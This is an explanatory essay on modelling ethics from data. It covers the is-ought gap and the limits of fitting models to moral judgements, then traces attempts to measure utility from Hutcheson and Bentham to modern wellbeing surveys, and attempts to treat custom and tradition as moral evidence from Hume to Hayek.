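# Modelling ethics from data: from observed utility and custom to machine learning of moral judgements

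## Three questions to ask of a model of ethics

Ethics is the study of how people ought to act and of what is good or bad. Most of it has proceeded by argument, but for about three centuries some philosophers, and later some economists, psychologists and computer scientists, have tried to base it on observation. They have measured what gives people pleasure, recorded what societies practise and approve, and collected people's verdicts on particular acts. More recently, they have used very large collections of these verdicts to train computer models that can produce verdicts on acts outside the collection.

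The habit of starting from what people already think is much older. Aristotle began his discussion of weakness of will with the *endoxa*, or reputable opinions, which he defined as the opinions of everyone, of the majority or of the wise (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). He then raised puzzles about them and was ready to reject some. Frede (2012), in *The Endoxon Mystique*, counts seven opinions in Aristotle's list and finds that he keeps only two of them intact. She argues that this procedure is an exception in Aristotle's work, not his general method.

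### Descriptive and normative claims

Here, a descriptive claim is about what people do, approve of, or judge to be right or wrong. An example is "Most people in this town think it wrong to eat horses," which a survey could settle. A normative claim is about what is right or good, or what someone ought to do, such as "It is wrong to eat horses." A person can accept the first example and reject the second without contradiction.

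People who agree on the facts often still disagree on normative questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Epistemology* gives the example of capital punishment. Two people may agree that it has no general deterrent value but disagree about whether it is ever justified, because one thinks it is the fitting punishment for certain crimes, whatever its consequences.

The Scottish philosopher David Hume gave the classic statement of the difference in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). He observed that every system of morality he had met starts with claims about what is or is not the case, concerning God or human affairs, then moves without notice to claims about what ought or ought not to be. Hume argued that this "ought" expresses "some new relation or affirmation", so writers need to give a reason why it follows from statements that are entirely different from it, which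 they usually do not. Later philosophers drew from this passage the is-ought gap, the principle that no normative conclusion follows from descriptive premises alone.

In *Hume On Is And Ought*, Falk gives the example that one cannot deduce "so one ought to be tolerant" from "tolerance brings peace". The argument needs another premise, such as "one ought to do what brings peace". That premise is itself normative, and no comparison of tolerant and intolerant societies supplied it. The same is true of surveys of moral opinion. Suppose nine people in ten judge an act to be wrong. To conclude that the act is wrong, one has to add that whatever nine people in ten judge wrong is wrong. Philosophers still argue over whether an "ought" can ever be derived from an "is", but any defence of this added premise will have to draw on something besides the survey.

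Facts still matter in ethics. Kauppinen (2014), in *Ethics and Empirical Psychology*, points out that even philosophers who rely entirely on armchair reasoning need facts to apply their principles. For example, perhaps one can know without any experiment that creatures capable of pleasure and pain deserve moral consideration, but it takes science to find out whether a fetus is such a creature.

Besides this warning, Hume offered a positive account of moral judgement. Just before the famous passage, he suggests that someone who examines a wilful murder from every side will find passions, motives, volitions and thoughts, but no further fact that is the vice. They find the vice only when they look inward and notice a sentiment of disapproval. That sentiment is also a matter of fact, but it is a fact about the person judging, and an investigator can collect such facts. Hume also thought it absurd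 to suppose a separate instinct behind each of the countless duties people recognise. Since nature usually produces variety from a few principles, he thought we should look for the few general principles behind our moral sentiments. Most people who have since modelled ethics from data have also wanted a small set of principles that yields a large set of verdicts.

### What a model of moral judgements is

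Here, a model is anything that takes a description of an act and returns a verdict. To build one, a researcher needs cases that people have already judged. The researcher describes each case by a list of features, which are the properties he or she chooses to record, such as whether anyone suffered harm, whether the agent intended the harm, and whether the agent broke a promise. The label of the case is the verdict that people gave, such as "wrong" or "acceptable".

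The researcher then sets some of the cases aside and looks for a rule that matches the labels of the rest, the training cases. The rule may be short enough to write on a card. It may be a formula that gives each feature a weight, adds up the weights of the features present and returns "wrong" when the total passes a threshold. Or it may be a neural network, a web of simple calculations with up to billions of adjustable numbers, from which nobody can read off a rule. Whatever the form, the researcher then applies it to the cases set aside, the test cases, and counts how often its verdict matches the human label. Without this check, a rule could score perfectly by memorising the training cases, including any mistaken labels, a problem statisticians call overfitting.

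Anyone who meets such a model can ask three things about it:

1. *The prediction question.* Does the model predict the judgements people make about new cases?
2. *The rules question.* Does the model recover the rules by which those people decide, with their weights and exceptions?
3. *The normative question.* Do those rules tell us what is right?

A score on test cases answers only the prediction question. A small invented example shows why even a good score can't answer the other two.

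### Two rules with the same score

Suppose a researcher has 100 judged cases. In 40 of them, one person deliberately hurts another by physical contact, such as a punch or a shove, and the judges label all 40 "wrong". In the other 60, nobody intends harm and nobody is hurt by physical contact. Someone returns a book late, for example, or wears a loud shirt to a funeral. The judges label all 60 "acceptable". The rule that only intended harm is wrong matches all 100 labels, and so does the rule that only harm by physical contact is wrong.

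To tell the two rules apart, we need cases that have intention without contact, or contact without intention. In an accidental collision, a cyclist rounds a corner and knocks down a pedestrian, causing harm by contact without intending it. In a poisoning by post, the killer intends harm but never touches the victim. The two rules give opposite verdicts on both cases. Putting 20 cases aside for a test would not help, and neither would adding a million more of the same sort, because intention and contact go together in those as well and both rules would score 100% again.

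Two other rules fit the original data just as well. One classifies an act as wrong only if it has both features, and the other does so if it has either.

| An act is wrong if it involves | Punch | Late book | Accidental collision | Poisoning by post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| intended harm | wrong | acceptable | acceptable | wrong |
| harm by contact | wrong | acceptable | wrong | acceptable |
| either of the two | wrong | acceptable | wrong | wrong |
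| both together | wrong | acceptable | acceptable | acceptable |

The first two columns represent the 100 cases, on which all four rules give the same verdicts. The verdicts on the collision and the poisoning together identify exactly one rule.

The number of rules that fit the data grows quickly with the number of features. Two yes-or-no features give four possible descriptions of an act, and so 2⁴ = 16 possible rules, if any assignment of verdicts to descriptions counts as a rule. The 100 cases fix the verdict on two descriptions and leave two open, so 2² = 4 rules fit. With ten features there are 1,024 possible descriptions. Even if the 100 cases all had different descriptions, 924 would remain open, and 2⁹²⁴ rules (a number with 279 digits) would fit. Nearly all of these rules are absurdly complicated, and a preference for simple rules excludes them. But that preference cannot decide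 between a rule based on intended harm and one based on harm by contact, because the two are equally simple.

So a model that passes the prediction question may still fail the rules question. In this example, we can find cases where the rules give different answers and ask people about them. The philosopher Quine (1970), in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, describes a situation where this method fails. Two grammars of English look quite different but determine exactly the same infinite set of correct sentences. Boys at one Danish school learn English from the first grammar, boys at another learn it from the second, and they all end up sounding alike. In Quine's terms, both grammars *fit* what every boy says, because they describe it correctly, but each *guides* only the boys who learned from it, because it is part of what causes them to speak as they do. Since the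 grammars agree on every sentence, testing a boy on sentences cannot show which one he learned.

The Danish boys can state the rules they learned, but native speakers mostly cannot. The linguist Noam Chomsky and his followers held that native speakers nevertheless have one particular set of rules implicitly in mind, and some psychologists have extended this idea to morality. The essay *Reviving Rawls Linguistic Analogy*, for instance, argues that all humans have a moral faculty that produces judgements from the causes and consequences of actions, and it uses linguistics as the model for studying that faculty. Quine was suspicious of rules that people follow without being able to state them, but he did not rule them out. He wanted to know what would count as evidence for them. If speakers really follow one of two equivalent grammars rather than the other, the difference must show up in what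 they are disposed to do beyond accepting and rejecting sentences. They might, for example, accept certain inferences or transformations and not others. He thought that asking speakers which grammar is the real one would not help, because the investigator does not yet know what the question means.

It seems to me fair to carry the point over to ethics — with one qualification.

When two rules give the same verdict on every possible act, anyone who only wants predictions can use whichever is more convenient. But collecting more verdicts can't show which rule describes how the ethical system works. That requires other evidence, such as which reasons the judges accept or which cases they treat as alike.

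People also do not always apply their own rules correctly. Kauppinen compares this to addition, where the concept determines how people should answer a sum, not how they will. He cites the Desmond case of 1868, in which Irish activists tried to blow up a prison wall to free their comrades and killed civilians nearby. The jury convicted them of murder, which implies intention, although they had clearly not intended the deaths. Kauppinen favours the explanation that the jurors' readiness to blame the bombers distorted their view of what the bombers had intended. He is writing about concepts such as intentional action, but the same problem arises for moral rules. A model that correctly applied the jurors' own rule would have been marked wrong on this case, because matching the verdict would have meant copying their mistake. The model that best captures people's rules may therefore have a less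 than perfect score.

### From the judges' rules to what is right

Even if a researcher overcame all these difficulties and knew exactly how people decide, that knowledge might settle little. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Psychology* describes a 1981 experiment that illustrates this. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. The first would save 200 people. The second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Most people chose the first. Another group read about the same programmes, described by deaths instead of lives saved. Under the first, 400 people would die. Under the second, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. Most of this group chose the second.

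A model with a feature for the wording, "saved" or "die", will predict these choices better than a model without it, and will describe more accurately how people decide. But it is useless as advice, because its output would favour the certain outcome under one wording and the gamble under the other, although the options are the same. Almost anyone would rightly want to exclude the wording as morally irrelevant, but that is a normative judgement, which the experiment cannot establish by showing that wording sways people.

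Changes of opinion over time raise the same problem on a larger scale. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, the dominant view in the United States and Europe was until recently that homosexuality is morally impure, and is now that gay sex is not inherently so. A model fitted to the earlier judgements and another fitted to the present ones might both predict well and recover the rules of their period, but they would still contradict each other. A relativist may reply that each is right for its own time. That is a philosophical theory and needs an argument, because neither model's score is evidence for or against it.

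Some writers on moral psychology make this separation. Mikhail (2011), in *R. M. Hare, Peter Singer, and the Distinction between Empirical and Normative Adequacy*, first considers how to describe a class of considered judgements correctly. These include judgements about whether one may turn a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of several. Mikhail then takes up normative adequacy separately.

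### Four kinds of data

Attempts to model ethics have used four kinds of data, and the three questions apply differently to each. The oldest modern attempts measure utility, or how good an outcome is for someone, whether as pleasure, satisfied preference or reported wellbeing. These data yield a moral verdict only when combined with a principle, for example, that the act producing the most utility is right.

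Custom, the second kind, is what societies practise, permit and punish. A practice usually implies a verdict, but people also keep up practices out of habit or fear, so the investigator has to infer what they approve of from what they do.

The other two kinds consist of explicit judgements about cases. Some investigators have relied on people selected for their experience, impartiality or training, and others have collected answers from crowds, lately numbering in the millions. Both choices have drawbacks. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, untrained people may miss what is at stake in a case, while people trained in philosophy probably come to it with a theory to protect. Crowds also differ from one another. In 1993 Jonathan Haidt and colleagues told stories about harmless but offensive acts to people of high and low socioeconomic status in Philadelphia and in two Brazilian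 cities, Porto Alegre and Recife. The people of lower status were more inclined to say that someone should stop or punish the offender. A model fitted to one of these groups would mispredict the other, and a model fitted to the pooled data might not describe either group.

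## Measuring utility, from Hutcheson in 1725 to wellbeing surveys

### Hutcheson's formulas

The Irish philosopher Francis Hutcheson promised "an Attempt to introduce a Mathematical Calculation in Subjects of Morality" on the title page of *An inquiry into the original of our ideas of beauty and virtue* (1725). He believed that people have a moral sense, which makes them approve of kindness before they consider whether it benefits them. The calculation was meant to show what they approve of and how much.

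Hutcheson wrote that we judge an action more virtuous the more happiness we expect from it and the more people share that happiness. The best action is therefore the one that "procures the greatest Happiness for the greatest Numbers". He allowed that the dignity of the people affected may make up for their small number, and that an immense harm to a few may outweigh a trifling good to many.

His formulas are about the person who acts. Let M (for "moment") be the quantity of public good that someone produces, B their benevolence and A their ability. Then

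M = B × A, and so B = M / A.

A shopkeeper with an ability of 2 who does 2 units of good has a benevolence of 1. A prince with an ability of 100 who does 50 units has a benevolence of 0.5. Since nobody can do more good than their ability allows, 1 is the maximum, and the shopkeeper has reached it. Hutcheson was delighted that people without rank or fortune could still attain "the most heroick Virtue".

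Self-interest complicates the sum. If I stands for the agent's own interest, then

B = (M − I) / A when interest pulled the same way as benevolence, and

B = (M + I) / A when the agent had to overcome it.

Suppose two people with an ability of 10 each do 6 units of good. If one does it partly for a gain of 2, B = (6 − 2) / 10 = 0.4. If the other gives up a gain of 2 to do it, B = (6 + 2) / 10 = 0.8. Hutcheson subtracted the gain only if the person would otherwise have done less good, so an unexpected reward does not reduce the person's virtue. A parallel formula, m = H × A, defines the moment of evil as hatred times ability.

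Hutcheson never said how to measure any of these quantities, and he conceded that applying mathematics to morals might at first seem "extravagant and wild". Later versions of the book omit the formulas but keep the propositions in words.

Still, the formula B = M / A is a claim about how people judge, and Hutcheson had a test for it. If we approved of people only for the good they do us, we would look at M and ignore A, as we do with property. Nobody likes a barren farm better on hearing that it yields as much as it can. But we do think better of a small kindness when we learn that it was all the person could manage. Like the accidental collision and the poisoning by post, this test uses a case where two rules give different answers.

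### Bentham's sum

Jeremy Bentham, the English legal reformer, was after a method for legislators, and he applied it to acts and their effects, leaving the agent's benevolence out. In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789) he listed seven circumstances on which the value of a pleasure or pain depends:

1. intensity
2. duration
3. certainty or uncertainty
4. propinquity or remoteness, meaning how soon it comes
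5. fecundity, the chance that more feelings of the same kind will follow
6. purity, the chance that feelings of the opposite kind will *not* follow
7. extent, the number of people affected

The first step is to add up the value of every pleasure the act seems likely to give one person, both at first and later, and do the same for the pains. The balance is the act's tendency for that person. The next step is to repeat this for everyone affected, add up the good balances and the bad ones separately, and compare the two totals.

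Bentham gave no numerical example, so this one is invented. A town can hold a concert in the square at night or in the afternoon. Suppose we multiply intensity by hours and by probability, a natural reading of Bentham, though he does not spell it out. Both concerts fall on the same day, so propinquity makes no difference.

At night, each of 200 listeners enjoys 3 hours at intensity 4, which makes 12. Each also has an even chance of 4 hours of mild tiredness the next day at intensity 1, which subtracts 2. Each of 80 neighbours loses 3 hours of sleep at intensity 5, a loss of 15, and has an even chance of 5 bad hours the next day at intensity 2, which adds 5 to the loss. In the afternoon, only 150 people come and they enjoy it a little less, at intensity 3, while the neighbours suffer slight annoyance at intensity 1 for the same 3 hours.

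| | Each listener | Each neighbour | All listeners | All neighbours | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night | 12 − 2 = +10 | −15 − 5 = −20 | +2,000 | −1,600 | +400 |
| Afternoon | +9 | −3 | +1,350 | −240 | +1,110 |

The afternoon concert has the higher balance. But if the night audience's enjoyment had an intensity of 6 instead of 4, the night's balance would rise to 1,600 and the answer would change. We can time the concerts and count the people, but Bentham's chapter includes no method for finding out whether the intensity was 4 or 6.

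Bentham did not expect anyone to follow the whole process before every moral judgement. He thought it enough to keep the process in view, since the closer actual reasoning comes to it, the more exact that reasoning is. He also denied that the method was new, because people already value property this way. An estate is worth more the longer one may hold it, the more certain one is to get it and the sooner it comes. Yet he admitted that nobody valuing land thinks of the intensity of the pleasures it will bring, because that depends on what each owner does with it. His best evidence that people already calculate this way therefore leaves out intensity, the hardest quantity to measure.

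### Mill's judges and Mill's proof

John Stuart Mill, who grew up among Bentham's followers, argued that pleasures differ in quality as well as quantity. To detect the difference in quality between two pleasures, he proposed collecting preferences only from people who know both. If all or nearly all of them decidedly prefer one, without feeling any moral obligation to do so, Mill held that it is the more desirable pleasure. He thought that such judges put the pleasures of the intellect above those of the body.

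Mill's reliance on judges who have tried both kinds of pleasure has a weakness that the Cambridge philosopher Henry Sidgwick identified in a similar argument of Plato's. Plato had argued that the sensualist should defer to the philosopher, who has tried both sensual and intellectual pleasures and prefers the intellectual ones. Sidgwick replied in *Methods of Ethics* (first published in 1874) that the philosopher's constitution may make the pleasures of the senses feeble for him, while the sensualist's mind may attain only "a thin shadow of the philosopher's delight". Having tried both kinds of pleasure does not make someone equally susceptible to both.

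In *Utilitarianism* (1863), Mill also tried to derive what is good from what people want. His argument has three steps. First, the only proof that an object is visible is that people see it, and in the same way the only evidence that something is desirable is that people desire it. Second, everyone desires their own happiness, so each person's happiness is a good to that person, and the general happiness is a good to everyone taken together. Third, people desire nothing else. When they seem to want virtue or money for its own sake, Mill argued, something they first wanted as a means to happiness has become part of it through association, as money has for a miser.

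The standard objection to the first step is that "visible" means *able to be seen*, but "desirable", in ethics, means *worth desiring*. That people desire a thing proves only that it can be desired. Atkinson (2009), in *J. S. Mill's "Proof" Of The Principle Of Utility*, reports that critics very commonly accuse Mill of deducing a value judgement from a purely factual statement here. According to the philosopher G. E. Moore, quoted in *J. S. Mill's Proof of the Principle of Utility and Psychological Egoism*, Mill makes a mistake about definition by supposing that "good" simply means "what is desired".

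Mill's defenders reply that he neither deduced nor defined anything. He opened the chapter by saying that ultimate ends cannot be proved in the ordinary sense, and he called desire the sole *evidence* that a thing is desirable. On this reading, he claimed only that if nobody had ever wanted happiness, no argument could have convinced anyone that it was worth having.

This answers Moore, but it isn't enough to support Mill's argument. People also desire revenge, and discounting that desire while trusting the desire for happiness requires a judgement about which desires are good evidence. The second step is weaker. Each person may want their own happiness without anyone wanting the total. Mill later explained in a letter that he meant only that if A's happiness is a good, and B's, and C's, then the sum of these goods must be a good. But that assumes that one person's happiness can be added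 to another's, which would require a unit of happiness.

### A unit of pleasure

In 1881 the Irish economist Francis Edgeworth proposed a unit for measuring pleasure in *Mathematical Psychics*. Experimenters on the senses had already been measuring the smallest difference in weight or brightness that a person can notice, and Edgeworth applied the same idea to pleasure. His unit is the just perceivable increment, the smallest increase in pleasure that someone can feel, and he counted all such increments as equal.

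Edgeworth treated all just perceivable increments of pleasure as equal. Someone could prefer one such increment to another only if it were noticeably more pleasant, but then it would contain at least two noticeable steps and would not be *just* perceivable. Edgeworth did not claim to have proved this. He compared the principle to the rule in probability theory that we count cases as equally likely when we have no reason to favour either, a rule that people act on but would find hard to justify.

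With a unit one can add. Happiness has three dimensions, which are the number of increments above zero, the time they last and the number of people who feel them. An hour at six increments for ten people equals an hour at two increments for thirty, since both come to sixty. To show what exact measurement would be like, Edgeworth imagined a "hedonimeter", a machine that continuously records the height of a person's pleasure as a curve. The area between the curve and the zero line is that person's happiness over the period, and the total for a population is the sum of these areas, or in his notation the integral

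∫∫∫ dp dt dn,

where p is pleasure, t is time and n is the number of people.

The economist Stanley Jevons accepted mathematical reasoning about one person's pleasures but denied that anyone could compare those of different people. Edgeworth replied that the two cases raise similar difficulties. He argued that we already have to assume that a step of pleasure today equals one tomorrow, so we may as well assume that one person's step equals another's. He granted that we only infer other people's pleasures, but thought that taking many measurements would compensate, as it does with a poor instrument. Taking more measurements helps with random errors, but it would not reveal a consistent difference, such as one group of people feeling each step twice as strongly as another.

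Edgeworth assumed that each extra portion of wealth adds less pleasure than the one before. If everyone has the same capacity for pleasure, equal shares then produce the greatest total pleasure. But if some people get more pleasure from the same means, they should have more. Edgeworth believed that such people existed, that they were the more highly "evolved", and that we could already roughly identify them. He also concluded that people below a certain level of capacity should have no children, though he added that such abstract rules would need modification in practice. The mathematics is sound enough, and the objectionable conclusions come from his assumptions about who feels more pleasure.

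### Sidgwick's doubts about memory

Edgeworth relied heavily on Sidgwick, the most careful of the utilitarians, who had much less confidence in the measurements. Sidgwick defined pleasure as feeling that a person, while having it, apprehends as desirable simply as feeling. In the method he called "empirical hedonism", a person seeking their own happiness imagines the series of feelings that each course of action would bring, then chooses the course whose series they judge preferable on the whole, allowing for probabilities.

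The judgement has to rely on memory, and Sidgwick found his own memory unreliable. He could easily imagine the uneasy waiting before a bout of sea-sickness but could hardly recall the nausea, although he remembered having judged at the time that the waiting was trifling by comparison. Past hardships often seem pleasant because we recall the excitement and not the pain. We overrate food when hungry and underrate it when full. Waiting for a calm moment wouldn't help, since some pleasures need desire or enthusiasm, and a calm person will underrate them. He couldn't trust a note made on the spot either, because someone absorbed in one pleasure tends to despise the others.

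A deeper problem than these practical ones is that we can compare two pleasures only in imagination, because we rarely have both at once. Sidgwick therefore called the claim that every pleasure has a definite degree an assumption "incapable of positive empirical verification", though experience does not contradict it either. He recommended averaging several estimates made in different moods, but expected only a rough approximation. He still compared pleasures in daily life, but concluded that another method to check the results would be highly desirable.

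### From pleasure to preference

Most economists instead stopped measuring pleasure. In *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932), Lionel Robbins of the London School of Economics attacked a popular argument for redistribution, which held that moving a pound from rich to poor raises total satisfaction because it means less to the rich. Robbins accepted that each further pound gives a person less satisfaction, but denied that anyone could observe whether the poor person's gain exceeds the rich person's loss. He argued that introspection cannot show what goes on in another person's mind, and that comparing two people's blood would not measure their satisfaction.

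In a 1938 note, Robbins described a Brahmin who heard an official explain Bentham's principles and objected that he was ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable. Robbins had no sympathy with the Brahmin but could find no observation that would prove him wrong. He concluded that the assumption that people are equally capable of satisfaction is an ethical postulate. Edgeworth had earlier held that people's capacities are unequal, and his mathematics did not settle the question either.

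In the same year the American economist Paul Samuelson showed that much of the theory of consumer behaviour needs no reference to feelings. Suppose that apples cost £1 and loaves £2, and that Ann spends £6 on four apples and one loaf. She could have bought two apples and two loaves for the same money, so her choice reveals that she prefers the first basket. If loaves cost £3 the next week and she spends £8 on two apples and two loaves, she contradicts her earlier choice, because the first basket would have cost only £7. Samuelson's axiom rules out such reversals. It concerns only purchases, so anyone with a record of prices and quantities can test it.

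"Utility" thus came to mean the order of a person's preferences. If Ann prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent this as well as 1,000, 10 and 1 do, and neither set can be compared with Ben's. In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern (1944) showed that consistent choices among gambles also fix the relative distances between a person's utilities, an idea that researchers later used to infer doctors' utilities from their decisions. But the zero and the unit of each person's scale remain arbitrary, so these utilities cannot be added across people either.

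This was a serious loss for ethics, because Bentham's sum was now impossible and the link between choice and benefit had become an assumption. People choose in ignorance or from habit. The economist Amartya Sen stressed in *Rational Fools* (1977) that they also sometimes choose out of commitment to something other than their own welfare. Someone who gives up a seat on a train, for example, may well have preferred to sit.

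### Experienced utility

In 1993 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and colleagues published an experiment in which people's choices conflicted with what they had felt. In one trial, volunteers held a hand in painfully cold water, at 14°C, for 60 seconds. In another, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed by about one degree but stayed unpleasant. When asked which trial they would rather repeat, 22 of 32 chose the longer one, even though it contained all the pain of the short trial and some more. By Samuelson's standard, they had revealed a preference for the longer trial.

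Kahneman, Peter Wakker and Rakesh Sarin (1997) drew the theoretical conclusion in *Back to Bentham?* They separated *decision utility*, which economists infer from choices, from *experienced utility*, which is how good or bad something feels. They then asked when one may add up moments of feeling as Edgeworth did, and gave three conditions. Adding a stretch of neutral feeling to an episode must leave its value unchanged. Raising the feeling at any moment must never make the episode worse. And replacing one part of an episode by a better part must improve the whole. If an observer's ranking of episodes meets these conditions, they proved, it is the ranking given by

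U = ∫ v(u(t)) dt,

where u(t) is the feeling at time t and v is a scale that never falls as feeling improves and gives neutral feeling the value 0. Duration counts fully in this formula, so that twice as long at the same level of pain is twice as bad.

People don't remember pain by adding it up over time. Donald Redelmeier and Kahneman (1996), in *Patients' memories of painful medical treatments*, had 154 patients rate their pain from 0 to 10 every minute during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible tube. The examinations lasted from 4 minutes to more than an hour. Afterwards the patients rated the total pain. These ratings tracked the pain at the worst moment and in the last three minutes, but had almost no correlation with the length of the procedure (0.03). Kahneman often illustrated this with two patients whose pain peaked at 8. One had an 8-minute examination that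 ended at 7, and the other had a 24-minute one that ended at 1. The average of peak and end was 7.5 for the first patient and 4.5 for the second, so the first remembered the examination as worse, although the second had suffered much more pain in total.

Redelmeier, Joel Katz and Kahneman (2003), in *Memories of colonoscopy*, then randomly assigned 682 patients either to the usual procedure or to one in which the doctor briefly left the tip of the instrument in place at the end, which is uncomfortable but not very painful. Patients in the extended group rated the pain of the final moments at 1.7 on average, against 2.5 in the other group. They also remembered the whole procedure as less unpleasant, 4.4 against 4.9, and were somewhat more likely to return for another colonoscopy over the following years.

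Sidgwick was therefore right to distrust memory, and its errors follow a pattern. The longer procedure was worse for the patients by the integral of their minute-by-minute ratings, because it added some minutes of discomfort. Yet the patients themselves later judged it better, and it may have brought some of them back for an examination that can prevent cancer. The minute-by-minute ratings reveal this conflict but don't settle which measure a doctor should care about. Kahneman and his colleagues had to assume an answer when they laid down their three conditions.

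### Do people use the scale alike?

Nobody can rate their feelings every minute for years, so large surveys ask people to do the summing themselves. A typical question is "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life nowadays?", with answers from 0 to 10. Britain's statistical office has asked large samples this question since 2011. Researchers compare the average answers of different groups, such as employed and unemployed people.

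The economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang (2019) argued in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* that such averages may mean very little, because the answers have an order but the distances between them are unknown. Suppose everyone in group A is "pretty happy", while half of group B is "not too happy" and half is "very happy". Three ways of scoring the answers, all of which respect their order, give different results. With scores of 0, 1 and 2, the groups tie with an average of 1. With 0, 1 and 3, B leads by 1.5 to 1. With 0, 2 and 3, A leads by 2 to 1.5.

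More elaborate statistics do not remove the problem. Researchers usually assume that the happiness underlying survey answers follows a bell curve, and Bond and Lang showed that unless the curves of two groups have exactly the same spread, some stretching of the scale will reverse their ranking. In each of nine well-known areas of happiness research, they reversed the standard result with a transformation they considered plausible. They also tested the assumption that different groups translate feelings into answers in the same way, and rejected it.

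One reply is to compare medians, since the person in the middle stays in the middle however the scale is stretched. This is correct but of limited use to a utilitarian, who wants to know the total. Another reply is that the stretching has to be severe before many results change sign, and people do not seem to use scales so unevenly. In *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, Caspar Kaiser and Andrew Oswald (2022) followed tens of thousands of people in three countries. The lower people rated their satisfaction with a job, a partner or a neighbourhood, the more likely they were to leave, and the relation was fairly close to a straight line. If a drop from 8 to 7 meant something quite different from a drop from 4 to 3, I would expect the line to bend more. I find this persuasive evidence that the steps of the scale are similar in size, but much less persuasive evidence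 that my 7 is the same as yours.

Daniel Benjamin and colleagues (2023) addressed that second question in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*. They asked about 3,350 people calibration questions, which ought to have the same answer for everyone, so differences in the answers show differences in how people use the scale. In a simple example, Ana and Ben rate the darkness of the same two grey squares. Ana answers 2 and 8, and Ben answers 4 and 7. If both use the scale evenly, Ben's answer is always 3 plus half of Ana's. His 5 for life satisfaction then corresponds to her 4, and his 7 to her 8, so a rise of two points for Ben is as large as a rise of four for Ana. Benjamin and colleagues found substantial differences in scale use, which were related to demographic characteristics. Adjusting for them changed some standard results but not others.

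The correction works only if people who are sparing with high numbers for other things are equally sparing when they rate their own lives. This is a weaker assumption than that everyone uses the scale the same way, and further surveys can partly check it. Robbins could still have objected that we can't infer with certainty how strongly two people feel from their agreement about grey squares.

### Adding up the answers

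Governments use measures of wellbeing even though the dispute is unresolved. British Treasury guidance from 2021 defines a "wellby" as a change of one point in life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10, for one person for one year, and recommends valuing it at about £13,000 in 2019 prices. The wellby descends from Edgeworth's unit and has the same three dimensions of intensity, time and number of people.

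Suppose a trial compares two programmes of equal cost. The first raises the satisfaction of 1,000 fairly contented people by 0.2 points for a year, a gain of 200 wellbies. The second raises the satisfaction of 100 very unhappy people by one point for a year, a gain of 100. If the scale is sound, the trial settles which programme produces more satisfaction, which moral argument could not do. But someone could accept every figure and still prefer the second programme because the worst off should come first, or think that the money belongs to people with a right to it, however satisfied they are. Answering these objections requires a reason why the total is what matters, and Mill's only support for this was his remark that goods add up.

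## Custom and tradition as evidence, from Hume to cross-cultural databases

### Hume's catalogue of praise and blame

Hume tried to base ethics on observation a generation before Bentham, but without adding up happiness. In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), he began with the qualities that people praise and blame in one another and looked for what the praised ones have in common. He called this the "experimental method", by which he meant drawing general maxims from a comparison of particular cases instead of deducing verdicts from an abstract principle.

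Hume observed that every language has one set of words that people use in a good sense and another that they use in a bad one, so anyone who knows the language can draw up a list of good qualities and another of bad ones. In a doubtful case, the investigator can ask whether he would like to have the quality ascribed to him, and whether a friend or an enemy would ascribe it. He uses reasoning only afterwards, to find a circumstance that everything on the good list shares and everything on the bad list lacks.

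Hume concluded that virtues are mental qualities "useful or agreeable to the person himself, or to others". People can therefore praise a quality for any of four reasons, and they praise some qualities, such as benevolence, for more than one.

| | Useful | Agreeable |
|---|---|---|
| To the person who has the quality | industry, frugality | cheerfulness |
| To other people | justice, honesty | wit, good manners |

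Hume was looking for causes. Jonathan Bennett called his modernised version of Hume's text *An Enquiry into the Sources of Morals*, because in Hume's day "principle" often meant a source of activity rather than a proposition. In Quine's terms, Hume wanted the rule that guides people's praise, but a list of praised qualities that all happen to be useful would establish only a rule that fits that praise.

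Hume's better evidence therefore concerns acts that stayed the same while beliefs about their effects changed. People naturally praise giving money to beggars, he wrote, but think less of it once they notice that it encourages idleness. The ancients admired the killing of tyrants until experience showed that it made princes more suspicious and cruel. Moralists had blamed luxury for corruption and civil war, but writers who argued that it promotes industry were changing that verdict. If people judged these acts for their own sake, learning about the effects should have made no difference. Hume gives no figures, however, and the "we" whose disapproval of alms he describes may have been a small group.

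The formula also covers any quality that is useful or agreeable to anyone at all, so it is hard to think of a praised quality that it excludes. When Hume did find exceptions, he kept the formula and rejected the praise. Catholic Europe had praised celibacy, fasting, humility and solitude for centuries. Hume called these the "monkish virtues", said that they serve no purpose, and moved them to the list of vices, where he thought people of sense already put them. By his own method they belonged on the list of virtues, since a great many people used the words in a good sense. He was now describing what people would praise if they were free of what he took to be superstition, rather than what they did praise.

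Hume knew that customs differ. In a dialogue printed with the *Enquiry*, one speaker describes a people who honour men guilty of incest and assassination, then reveals that he meant admired figures of antiquity. The other replies that the Rhine flows north and the Rhône south, though both rise in the same mountains and obey the same gravity. On this view, peoples with the same principles will reach different verdicts if their circumstances and beliefs differ.

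### The argument from tradition

Hume's examples depend on people being able to find out what a practice does. Edmund Burke, the Irish-born politician, doubted that they usually can. His *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790) attacks the French revolutionaries for wanting to rebuild their country's institutions from first principles. He argued that each person's private stock of reason is small, so people do better to draw on the "general bank and capital of nations, and of ages". In his view, many generations have adjusted an old custom to difficulties they never wrote down, so a philosopher's failure to see a reason for it is little evidence that none exists.

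The economist Friedrich Hayek turned this into a theory of selection in *The Fatal Conceit* (1988). He held that nobody designed the rules of property, contract and honest dealing or foresaw their effects. Groups adopted different rules, often for religious or mistaken reasons. Those whose rules happened to support more people grew, and outsiders joined or copied them. The advantage can be tiny. If a rule makes a group grow by 0.1% a year, after 50 years the group will be about 5% larger than a neighbour that started at the same size and did not grow, a difference nobody would notice. After 1,000 years it will be 2.7 times as large.

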